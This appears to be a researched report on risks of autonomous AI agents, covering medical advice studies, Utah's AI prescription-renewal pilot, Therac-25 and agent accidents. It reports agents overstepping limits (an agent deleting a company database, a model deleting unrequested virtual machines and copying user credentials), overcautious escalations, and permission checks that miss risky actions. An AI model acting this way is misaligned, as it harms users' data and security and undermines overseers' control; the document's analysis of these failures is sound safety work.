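In medicine, an AI model can advise a clinician, who decides what to do, or act on a patient's care without anyone reviewing the decision first. Most of the evidence on harm concerns advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested how often following such advice could hurt a patient, and they have since extended the study to models from 2026.

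The researchers started with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altering details to protect the patients. Doctors selected ten variations of each case that should not change the correct advice, which brought the total to 1,100 tasks across ten specialties. A panel of 29 physicians then considered 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and rated how harmful it would be to take each one wrongly or fail to take it. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

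The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed. In the rest, it recommended something harmful. Performance also fell on the variations, even though the correct advice was the same.

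These percentages measure potential harm, not actual injuries, to someone whose doctor followed the advice as a complete plan. An AI model graded the answers and often treated an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide anyway. The cases were also difficult enough for a doctor to have consulted a specialist, so the rates may not apply to routine visits.

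*IatroBench* (2026) is a smaller piece of evidence that supports the same conclusion. It scored six models separately for omission and commission, and all six did worse on omission. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model's commission score exceeded 0.61. Anthropic's Opus had the best omission score, but an Opus model also graded the answers, so that ranking deserves some caution.

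Almost all the database accidents happened because an agent took a harmful action, not because it failed to act. An agent that stops before running a command usually leaves the data intact, so stopping is a sensible default when it is unsure. In medicine, doing nothing can also cause harm because the illness continues. Wu and colleagues calculated that always doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they evaluated.

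An operator therefore has to include harmful failures to act in p, along with harmful actions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that renewing a prescription has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and letting it lapse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an equally serious one. An agent that refused every renewal would never take a harmful action, but it would cause ten times as many serious injuries as one that approved every renewal.

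A permission prompt or automatic check that reviews proposed actions cannot catch the agent's failure to propose a necessary one. Making the check stricter may increase omissions by blocking treatment that the patient needs. A check for omissions would have to examine the patient's whole situation and work out what is missing, which is much closer to redoing the original job.

Clinicians can make this problem better or worse. Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors work through cases with and without AI help. They did better with AI, but they often left its useful suggestions out of their plans and still scored below many AI systems working alone.

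### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI system from the startup Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions and could eventually act before any doctor reviews its decision. The state made an agreement with Doctronic on 6 January 2026. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to renew prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

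The agreement covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, describes a list of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. Other accounts put the number of drugs at 190 or 191. The AI cannot start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and Doctronic has excluded injectable drugs.

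Human review decreases in three phases. According to a contract summary by Healthesystems, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision, but only afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of decisions each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead applies the 250 threshold to prescriptions in each class of medication. That would mean many more checks, but even these would reveal little about an error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals.

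In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disagreements, and at least one of the two considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. Neither physician approved the other 3%, about 2% of all requests, based on the information the AI had collected. Some of those renewals may still have been harmless.

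The AI did not recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians judged 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious, or up to 9% of all requests. Unnecessary caution was therefore probably more common than unjustified approval. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. This would reduce delays for patients but might let more unsafe renewals through.

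The sample was small, and the physicians who reviewed the decisions worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, in an update about three months into the pilot, stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician still had to authorise every renewal, so the absence of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and the physicians together.

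Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more companies with pilots in the state by October: Legion, Nolla and August AI.

Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable, according to Drug Topics (2026). A Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even when the AI makes the decision alone, so a doctor could be responsible for a renewal that no doctor saw beforehand. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract. That promise concerns the state's own enforcement and presumably does not prevent an injured patient from suing.

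In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and called for the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce rejected the request in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase but does not settle whether the later phases are safe. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review will become episodic as the pilot advances.

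Doctronic's founders argue that the current system is more dangerous. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, they wrote that 125,000 people die each year because patients do not take their medication as prescribed. They are right to include the harm from missing medicine, but the pilot could prevent fewer deaths than that. Matt Pavelle, a founder who co-wrote the post, told Fierce Healthcare that only about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles to getting a prescription, and some of those obstacles, such as cost, would remain after an automatic renewal.

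A quick renewal can also miss a side effect. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who asks for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then considers whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's AI has to screen for new side effects, but it can act only on what the patient reports and the records it can access. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's regular provider.

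### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, shows how a medical system can work normally for a long time and still contain a lethal fault. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

The machine could treat shallow tissue with electrons or deeper tissue with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target on a turntable. In electron mode, the target moved out of the way and magnets spread a weaker beam. If the machine used the stronger beam without the target, the patient received a concentrated dose of radiation.

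At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine selected X-rays by mistake, then used the cursor keys to change the setting to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. According to lecture slides from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the software checked for a change of mode only while setting the first magnet. If the operator changed the mode after that but before the eight seconds were up, one part of the program kept the X-ray settings while another moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine could then deliver the X-ray beam with no target in place.

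This fault occurred only when an operator made a correction quickly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* reports that the Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. Operators became faster with practice, so the chance of triggering the fault probably rose over time. An estimate of that chance based on a long accident-free record with slower operators would have been too low.

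The machine displayed "Malfunction 54", which its manuals did not mention. After a second patient received an overdose, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated, and he and the operator reproduced the error by typing quickly. AECL had been unable to reproduce an earlier accident elsewhere. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) says the company guessed that switches on the turntable had failed and redesigned their circuit, but the later accidents still happened. At least one of the other overdoses came from a different software fault.

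### Size, visibility and delay

Knight's and AECL's systems each had a fault that lay dormant until an unusual combination of events triggered it. Each system also produced a warning, but the people who saw it did not know what it meant. An AI agent could fail in much the same way in either field, but investigators may find no faulty line of code to repair.

One financial fault can affect thousands of transactions in minutes, and the total loss can exceed what the firm owns. A medical error usually injures one patient at a time, but an automated system that renews prescriptions could repeat the same mistake for every patient who takes a particular drug. A firm can cap its financial exposure at a sum it can afford to lose. A hospital can limit how many patients a new system treats, but no such limit makes a patient's death acceptable.

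Financial losses are also easier to see than medical injuries. Knight's staff noticed the growing position almost as soon as the market opened, and anyone can inspect the Lobstar Wilde transfer on the blockchain. Patients, however, are often already ill, so doctors may attribute an injury to the disease. Omissions are even harder to notice because there may be no record of the test or treatment the patient should have received.

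Medical harm can take months to appear. After one Therac-25 overdose in Yakima, Washington, the patient's tissue began to die six to eight months later. The hospital reported its suspicions to AECL in January 1986. AECL replied that it did not think its machine was responsible and that it knew of no similar injuries, though a hospital in Georgia had already contacted it about one.

A delay like this gives an automated system time to repeat an error. If an agent renewed 100 prescriptions a day and made a particular harmful mistake once in 1,000 renewals, it would make about 18 such mistakes in the six months before the first injury became apparent. A random review of 5% to 10% of renewals would include only one or two of them on average, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake.

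## Four views of what should govern the risk

People who agree about how an accident happened can still disagree about what should have prevented it. After PocketOS lost its database, one engineer might say that the agent needed a proven record before it touched live systems. Another might say that no single login should have allowed so much damage. A model developer might look for the fault in the model's training, and an advocate of automation might ask how often human engineers delete databases. Each response reflects a wider view, with serious supporters, of how to control the risk.

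### Low stakes and high stakes

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can correct an error before it does lasting harm. Christiano drew this distinction in *Low stakes alignment*, which is about training advanced AI, but it applies equally well to a company's agent. He calls a situation low-stakes if only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a low-stakes situation, developers can retrain an agent that starts making a new kind of mistake and lose little in the meantime. They don't have to anticipate every unusual situation, because the agent can learn from each one as it arises.

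He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the final outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can use the result of a decision to retrain the system. Over T decisions, the system's total shortfall compared with a well-behaved one should stay within a constant multiple of ρk√T. The shortfall per decision is then at most about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows.

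Suppose a decision can cost at most $5 and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. If we ignore the constant in the formula, the average shortfall is at most 50 cents per decision after a million decisions and 5 cents after 100 million. If a decision can cost $2 million, the limit after a million decisions is $200,000 per decision, which is too high to offer any protection.

The known proof of this bound covers convex problems, in which any low point that training settles into is the lowest one. Neural networks don't have this property, and Christiano doesn't prove the bound for them, but he expects them to behave similarly in practice.

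In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as something so harmful that people would refuse to accept it even once. He judges a system by its probability of catastrophic failure and, separately, by the reward it earns if there is none, so that a long run of small successes can't offset a disaster.

Training on real catastrophes would mean letting them happen first, so Christiano suggests using simulated ones. A second AI system tries to invent situations in which the first will cause a disaster, and a judge decides whether it has succeeded. Each disaster becomes a training example with a penalty. The first system returns to real work only after the second has failed a set number of times.

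Christiano warns that this method has serious problems and probably can't work alone. The method also assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, an assumption that a commenter on the post called somewhat strong. It is reasonable for a database agent that can always refuse to act, but it may not hold for a medical system, because refusing treatment can also kill.

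The same agent can face low stakes in one setting and high stakes in another. An agent that edits a document with a saved version history can make many mistakes with little harm. The PocketOS agent's deletion request was high-stakes because Railway's API carried it out at once. Railway later added a 48-hour delay, which lowered the stakes of the same request, provided that somebody notices the mistake in that time.

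### Show a low failure rate before granting autonomy

Some researchers want proof that an agent is reliable before it works unsupervised. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. A programmer who reviews each change that a coding assistant suggests can catch its errors, but nobody reviews the refunds that a customer-service agent issues by itself. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might therefore be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

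The Princeton group borrows from industries where a failure can kill people. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and the US Federal Aviation Administration targets one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Similarly, a company could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed trial to production. Utah's prescription pilot roughly follows this approach by reducing human review as the system builds a track record.

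On this view, developers can't rely on general progress to supply the evidence. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from capability, and in their tests of 15 models it improved much more slowly than accuracy. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can still have a good average. Any decline in safety should count as breaching a hard limit, however good the other scores are.

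The paper's separate safety score has a version of the problem it is meant to avoid. The score is one minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, with low, medium and high severity counting as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. The paper also reports probability and average severity separately, which would distinguish these agents. But the scale counts the worst violation as only four times as severe as the mildest, so a deleted database can look far too similar to a small billing error.

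Critics can reasonably object that this standard requires evidence that nobody can collect. Testing may show that an agent fails less than once in a thousand actions, but a large operator may need a rate thousands of times lower. An agent can also pass every test and then meet a situation that the tests didn't include. Useful agents may never qualify under a strict standard, and certification under a loose one may make operators careless.

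Rabanser and colleagues partly accept this. They warn that developers can optimize for a score without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies might use good results to justify deploying an agent too early. They consider reliability tests necessary, but say operators also need human oversight, sandboxes and monitoring. A modest test can still be useful without proving that an agent is safe. If an agent deletes the wrong records twice in a thousand trials, the operator knows enough to keep it out of production.

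### Assume the agent will fail and limit the damage

Security and infrastructure engineers usually assume that any component will eventually fail, so they try to ensure that its failure doesn't destroy anything important. Crane took this position after losing the PocketOS database. He blamed Railway's architecture more than the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

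Crane anticipated the reply that he should have used a better model. He was already paying for what he considered the best one available and had given it explicit safety rules, but it deleted the data anyway. He concluded that a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, is "advisory, not enforcing." A model can read a rule and still break it, but a server that rejects all deletion requests stops the deletion even if the model attempts it. Techzine's account of the accident made the same point.

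He called for five changes before any company markets agent access to systems that can destroy data:

- Destructive operations should need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message.
- Customers should be able to restrict a token to particular operations, environments and resources.
- Backups should not share a volume with the data they protect.
- Hosting companies should publish commitments about how quickly they will recover lost data.
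- Vendors should not rely on system prompts as the only safeguard.

Railway disputed parts of Crane's account but largely shared his view of the remedy. Abdelwahab wrote that destructive actions should be slow and recovery fast, with the point of no return as far as possible from a single click. He recommended Railway's connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens, covers only the projects the user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. He went too far in claiming that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has granted access to it.

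The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory behind this approach in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of a system affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because they give the system more parts that can interact.

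PocketOS fits this description well. The token had a power its owner didn't know about, and nine seconds was too short for a human to react. Railway's 48-hour delay loosened the coupling without making the agent more reliable.

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, offers a different account in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the system as a whole did not enforce the limits that would have kept it safe. An accident can therefore happen even when every part meets its specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was that the software treated a brief false signal from the unfolding landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers had expected noise from the sensors, and the software did what its requirements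 specified.

Leveson separates reliability from safety, which complicates the demand for a low failure rate. A very reliable agent can still do great harm if the system around it is badly designed, and good system design may make an unreliable agent harmless. The Therac-20, an earlier AECL radiation machine, had the same software fault that later injured patients in Tyler, but its independent hardware circuits blocked the overdose, so the fault was only a nuisance.

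Perrow and Leveson would give operators different advice. Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because no organization could run them safely for long. An operator who followed him might keep agents away from certain systems. Leveson believes better design can prevent such accidents, so she would look for the missing limit and add it.

Limits also make an agent less useful. In a post about its coding agent, Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding, because users have to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access that breaks the isolation. OpenAI first offered its cloud version of Codex with no internet access, then relaxed this after users asked for more control. Some jobs also require the action that could do harm. A refund agent has to be able to send money, and a system that renews prescriptions has to be able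 to authorize them.

The engineers' best answer is that many limits barely reduce an agent's usefulness. PocketOS needed a token to add and remove domains, and one restricted to that purpose would have worked equally well. A refund agent needs to be able to send money, but probably not $400,000 to one customer.

### Train and screen the failures down

Model developers can also reduce the risk by treating destructive actions as a product defect and fixing it. An operator can restrict only its own agents, but an improved model reaches every customer, including those without backups or sandboxes. This is a strong argument for improving the model, since careless users presumably suffer many of the accidents.

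OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training a coding agent to leave its user's edits alone. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during the job. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, a second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent earned a reward if it preserved those edits. OpenAI also added instructions telling the agent to ask the user about such conflicts.

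OpenAI built a new test to measure the effect. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that scores for avoiding destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% to 88%, so failures fell from 34% to 12%. He welcomed the progress but said 12% is still too high for users to relax. OpenAI designed the test around situations where this mistake is likely, so 12% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, and the score may be a poor guide to other kinds of deletion.

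Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's log of its own agents' misbehavior. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent tried to help but did more than the user would have approved. It distinguishes overeagerness from an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as when an agent assumes a shared resource is a test copy.

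An overeager agent needs training in restraint, while an agent that is wrong about its target needs training in checking where a path or identifier leads. OpenAI's training on user edits mainly rewards restraint. Most of the accidents reported since 2025 involved an error about scope, so an agent could learn to respect every user edit and still delete the wrong folder. If its own account is right, the PocketOS agent apparently made both kinds of error. It took an action nobody had requested and expected it to affect only staging.

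Training doesn't have to remove every failure if a separate check blocks some of the rest. Anthropic's auto mode uses another model to judge risky actions before they run. In a test on 52 real overeager actions, the check missed 17%. Anthropic argues that the check can be imperfect and still worthwhile, because many users would otherwise turn off permission prompts altogether. But the company warns against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

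Progress may not be steady either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions or deletions. A developer can fairly reply that products often get worse in one respect before a later version fixes the problem, but the fix does little for a customer who lost data to the version in between. Customers also mostly have to rely on the developer's own measurements.

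### Compare the agent with the human alternative

Advocates of automated driving and medicine object to judging a system by its worst failure alone. Human drivers and doctors make fatal mistakes too. If an automated system would cause fewer deaths, every year of delay leads to more deaths, even though nobody can name the people it would have saved.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made this case for driving in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios. Early cars would prevent some deaths immediately, and experience on the road would help developers improve them.

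Doctronic's founders make a similar argument about prescription renewals, pointing to patients who die because they don't take their medicine. Suppose doctors seriously injure 10 in every 10,000 patients and an AI system would injure 6. If a regulator keeps the existing system until the AI is perfect, a health service with a million patients a year will have 400 more serious injuries each year than it would with the AI.

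The argument depends on which humans the system is compared with. A careful, sober driver could be worse off switching to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. In medicine, the relevant alternative might be a doctor who uses AI advice rather than a doctor working alone. The argument also needs a reliable estimate of the automated system's failure rate, including its rare failures, which is the same evidence the Princeton researchers want before deployment.

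Kalra and Groves's point about learning on the road also conflicts with Christiano's distinction. Developers can safely learn from errors during use only if the errors don't do too much harm before they are corrected. Engineers may learn from a fatal crash, but too late to help the person it killed. Advocates of learning on the road therefore have to argue that the lives saved elsewhere justify those deaths, not that the stakes are low.

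### The ruin argument

In an average, a gain in one place offsets a loss in another, but the person who suffers the loss may never receive the gain. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, illustrates this in *Skin in the Game* (2018) with a casino. If a hundred people gamble on the same day and one goes bankrupt, the other 99 can carry on, but if one person gambles every day and goes bankrupt on day 28, that person can't keep gambling.

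The same difference can affect whether a firm chooses to use an agent. Suppose a firm earns $600,000 a year with human staff and $1 million with an agent, but each year the agent has a 2% chance of causing an accident that bankrupts the firm and wipes out that year's profit. Over 20 years, a thousand such firms would earn an average of about $16.3 million each with agents, compared with $12 million with human staff. But about 332 of the firms with agents would go bankrupt. An investor who held a small share in every firm would prefer the agents, while a founder who owned only one firm might sensibly refuse to use one.

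A patient's choice is different because death is equally final whether a doctor or a machine causes it. If an AI system lowers the chance of a fatal error from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the ruin argument is no reason to prefer the doctor, and the patient should choose the lower risk.

The same argument arises when an automated system can fail for everyone at once. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 patients, doctors make independent fatal errors at a rate of 2 in 10,000, so two patients die on average. An AI system makes no individual errors, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared fault that kills all 10,000 patients. It causes one death on average, so each patient is safer with it. But by using it, the town accepts a small chance that every patient dies, an outcome its doctors would almost certainly never have caused.

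Advocates of automation can reply that institutions exist to spread such losses. A firm can pay a yearly insurance premium instead of bearing a small risk of bankruptcy, and a health service can introduce a system gradually so that a shared fault affects few patients. These are good answers when failures are independent or exposure is limited. But insurance cannot undo a patient's death, and an insurer that covers a thousand firms using the same agent may face a thousand claims in one week.

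Human staff can also cause a ruinous loss, as they did at Knight Capital. The ruin argument therefore supports choosing whichever option, human or AI, is less likely to cause a loss the firm can't survive, even if that option earns less on average.

### How the views combine

Most developers and operators already combine these approaches. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid destructive actions and, by default, ran it in a sandbox that restricted edits to the user's project. In an explanation quoted by Willison, Sottiaux said the later $HOME deletions most commonly involved both a mistake by the model and a missing sandbox, which supports using both measures.

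Several imperfect measures together can reduce the risk more than one good one, as a rough calculation shows. The firm whose agents take 29,000 irreversible actions a year would have about three failures a year at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If training reduced these failures as much as it did in OpenAI's test, about one a year would remain. A check with a 17% miss rate would then let through about one every six years. If delays like Railway's made nine in ten of the remaining failures reversible, the firm would expect a permanent loss less than once in 50 years.

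That result assumes the measures fail independently, and they might not. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its check correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorize overwriting the project's history. The same vague request that misleads the agent can mislead the check, so adding a check may reduce the risk by less than the multiplication suggests.

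Limits on damage can also settle part of the dispute between waiting for proof and deploying early. An operator can reduce Christiano's ρ by capping what one action can destroy, and his k by finding and correcting errors sooner. If both are small enough, the agent's average performance is a reasonable guide, and the operator can learn from the mistakes it makes in use and give it more authority as evidence accumulates.

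Extending an agent's authority in stages works well when the agent edits code in a sandbox. It works less well when the next stage makes a new kind of mistake possible, because a clean record inside the sandbox is little evidence about errors that can only happen outside it. It also can't protect a patient from a single fatal decision. In such cases, those who want proof first and those who worry about the harm done by waiting still disagree.

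### Where the views part

Part of the remaining disagreement concerns values, such as how much average benefit a firm should give up to avoid ruin. The rest turns on four questions of fact:

- Do more capable models make fewer destructive mistakes? If they do, developers can reduce the risk for everyone through ordinary progress. If they don't, operators will need the same restrictions on the next model as on the last.
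- Can anyone measure a rare failure before deployment? A required failure rate means little without such a measurement, and neither does a claim that an agent is safer than a human.
- Do human reviewers and automatic checks stop harmful actions? If they catch nearly all of them, an unreliable agent may be acceptable. If they miss the same unusual cases as the agent, they may provide false confidence.
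- Can operators confine the damage or undo it? If they can, they don't need to know the exact failure rate. If they can't, as with many payments and medical decisions, they have to prevent the failure or decide whether the benefits justify it.

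## Whether more capable models make fewer destructive mistakes

Recent models do less damage than older ones in most tests of destructive behavior, but the improvement has not been steady. Greater capability could raise or lower the risk. A better agent should be able to work out where a file path leads or whether a database is live, and most of the accidents reported since 2025 involved getting this kind of fact wrong. But it can also get around an obstacle that would have stopped an older agent, and users will probably trust it with longer tasks and wider permissions.

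### The Princeton reliability study

Most of the evidence comes from companies that test their own models. The main exception is the study by Rabanser and colleagues of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Its newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol or its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

The Princeton researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Another group had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton researchers used only the other 26. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also ran the tasks with reworded instructions,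 faulty tools and altered data formats.

They scored four aspects of reliability. One of them, consistency, is whether the agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for that task is (2s − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1. This is reasonable because an operator can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but can't plan around failures that come and go.

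Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy. Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it has failed. The researchers tested this by asking it to rate its confidence after each task. Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are.

Overall reliability, which averages the first three scores and leaves out safety, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models handled broken tools well, but many still failed when the researchers reworded a request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to do the same task.

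The results for confidence matter most for accidents. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate than older models' was. But on GAIA, recent models were no better than older ones at giving lower confidence to the tasks they failed, and a few were worse. An agent that is bad at this will often not know when to stop and ask for help.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately as models become more capable. They accept that a model that never fails would not need this, since it is consistent by definition, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Two agents with the same accuracy can also carry very different risks if one fails on a known group of tasks and the other fails at random.

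### Fewer violations in recent models

The safety results are more encouraging. An AI model read the record of each τ-bench run and looked for four kinds of violation: changing something without authorization, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify a customer's identity, and letting a customer get around the airline's policy. Recent models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and each company's most capable models had the best compliance scores. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and severe violations were rare.

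This is the best independent evidence that newer models make fewer harmful mistakes, but each model made only 130 runs, five at each of 26 tasks, which is too few to detect an error that happens once in thousands of tasks. The AI judge can also be wrong, and an agent at an airline service desk has few chances to destroy data.

The study's safety score can still make a dangerous agent look acceptable, because it counts a severe violation as only four times as bad as a mild one. An agent that commits a severe violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.90, the same as one that commits a mild violation in 40%.

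The researchers' separate harm score has a different problem. It is one minus the average severity, counting only tasks with violations. If an agent commits eight mild and two severe violations in 100 tasks, its average severity is 0.4 and its harm score is 0.6. If a new version eliminates the mild violations but keeps both severe ones, the average severity rises to 1 and the harm score drops to 0, even though the new version is safer. An operator would learn more from a count of severe violations.

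### OpenAI's test for overwritten work

OpenAI has the longest public series of results on accidental data loss. It began in November 2025 with the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which warned that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run dangerous commands. The test used for these results gives an agent a coding task in which the user's changes appear among the files. The agent passes if it does not overwrite or delete those changes.

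OpenAI was already training this model to leave a simulated user's edits alone, and it repeated the training for the next two coding models, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and the GPT-5.3-Codex card. The score had reached 88% by GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. Because OpenAI trained its models on the behavior it was testing, the rise is good evidence that the training worked but weak evidence about the effect of general capability.

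The score then fell from 88% for GPT-5.5 to 83% for the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's July 2026 figures, so Sol overwrote the user's work about 40% more often. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards".

The comparison is not quite fair to Sol, because OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, whereas it trained GPT-5.6 to protect the user's work without them. Without those instructions, GPT-5.5 might have scored below 83%. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision to build the protection into the model, which makes sense because a customer might omit the instructions. But customers who had relied on them still got a model that overwrote more work in the test.

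Within the GPT-5.6 family, larger models were better at avoiding data loss. Sol scored 83%, the mid-sized Terra 81% and the small Luna 73%. OpenAI also measured how often each model completed the task correctly without overwriting anything. This measure is useful because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score for avoiding data loss. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 44% on it, so in the runs where they left the user's work alone, GPT-5.5 finished the task correctly 50% of the time and Sol 53%.

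### When persistence causes damage

Sol was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things its user had not intended. To measure this before release, OpenAI took records of its own staff's coding sessions, cut them off partway through and had each model continue. Another model simulated the results of the tool calls, so no real system changed. A monitoring model then rated the agent's behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

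OpenAI found that Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though both did so rarely. It saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company, so the simulation probably didn't cause the difference. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, especially when the model reasoned at length or was told to keep going.

In one internal case, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. A less persistent agent would have reported that the machines were missing.

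In another case, a remote job could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched the user's computer for stored credentials and copied them to the remote machine so the job could run. The user had asked it to keep the job going but had not authorized it to move credentials. The PocketOS agent had similarly used the token it found.

These cases show how greater capability can raise the risk. Rewarding an agent for completing tasks tends to make it more persistent, because it completes fewer tasks when it gives up easily. Unless the training also penalizes unauthorized shortcuts, the agent may learn to take them. OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol's coding work, particularly in long sessions. Users began reporting deleted files and databases within weeks of Sol's release.

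### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of one instruction

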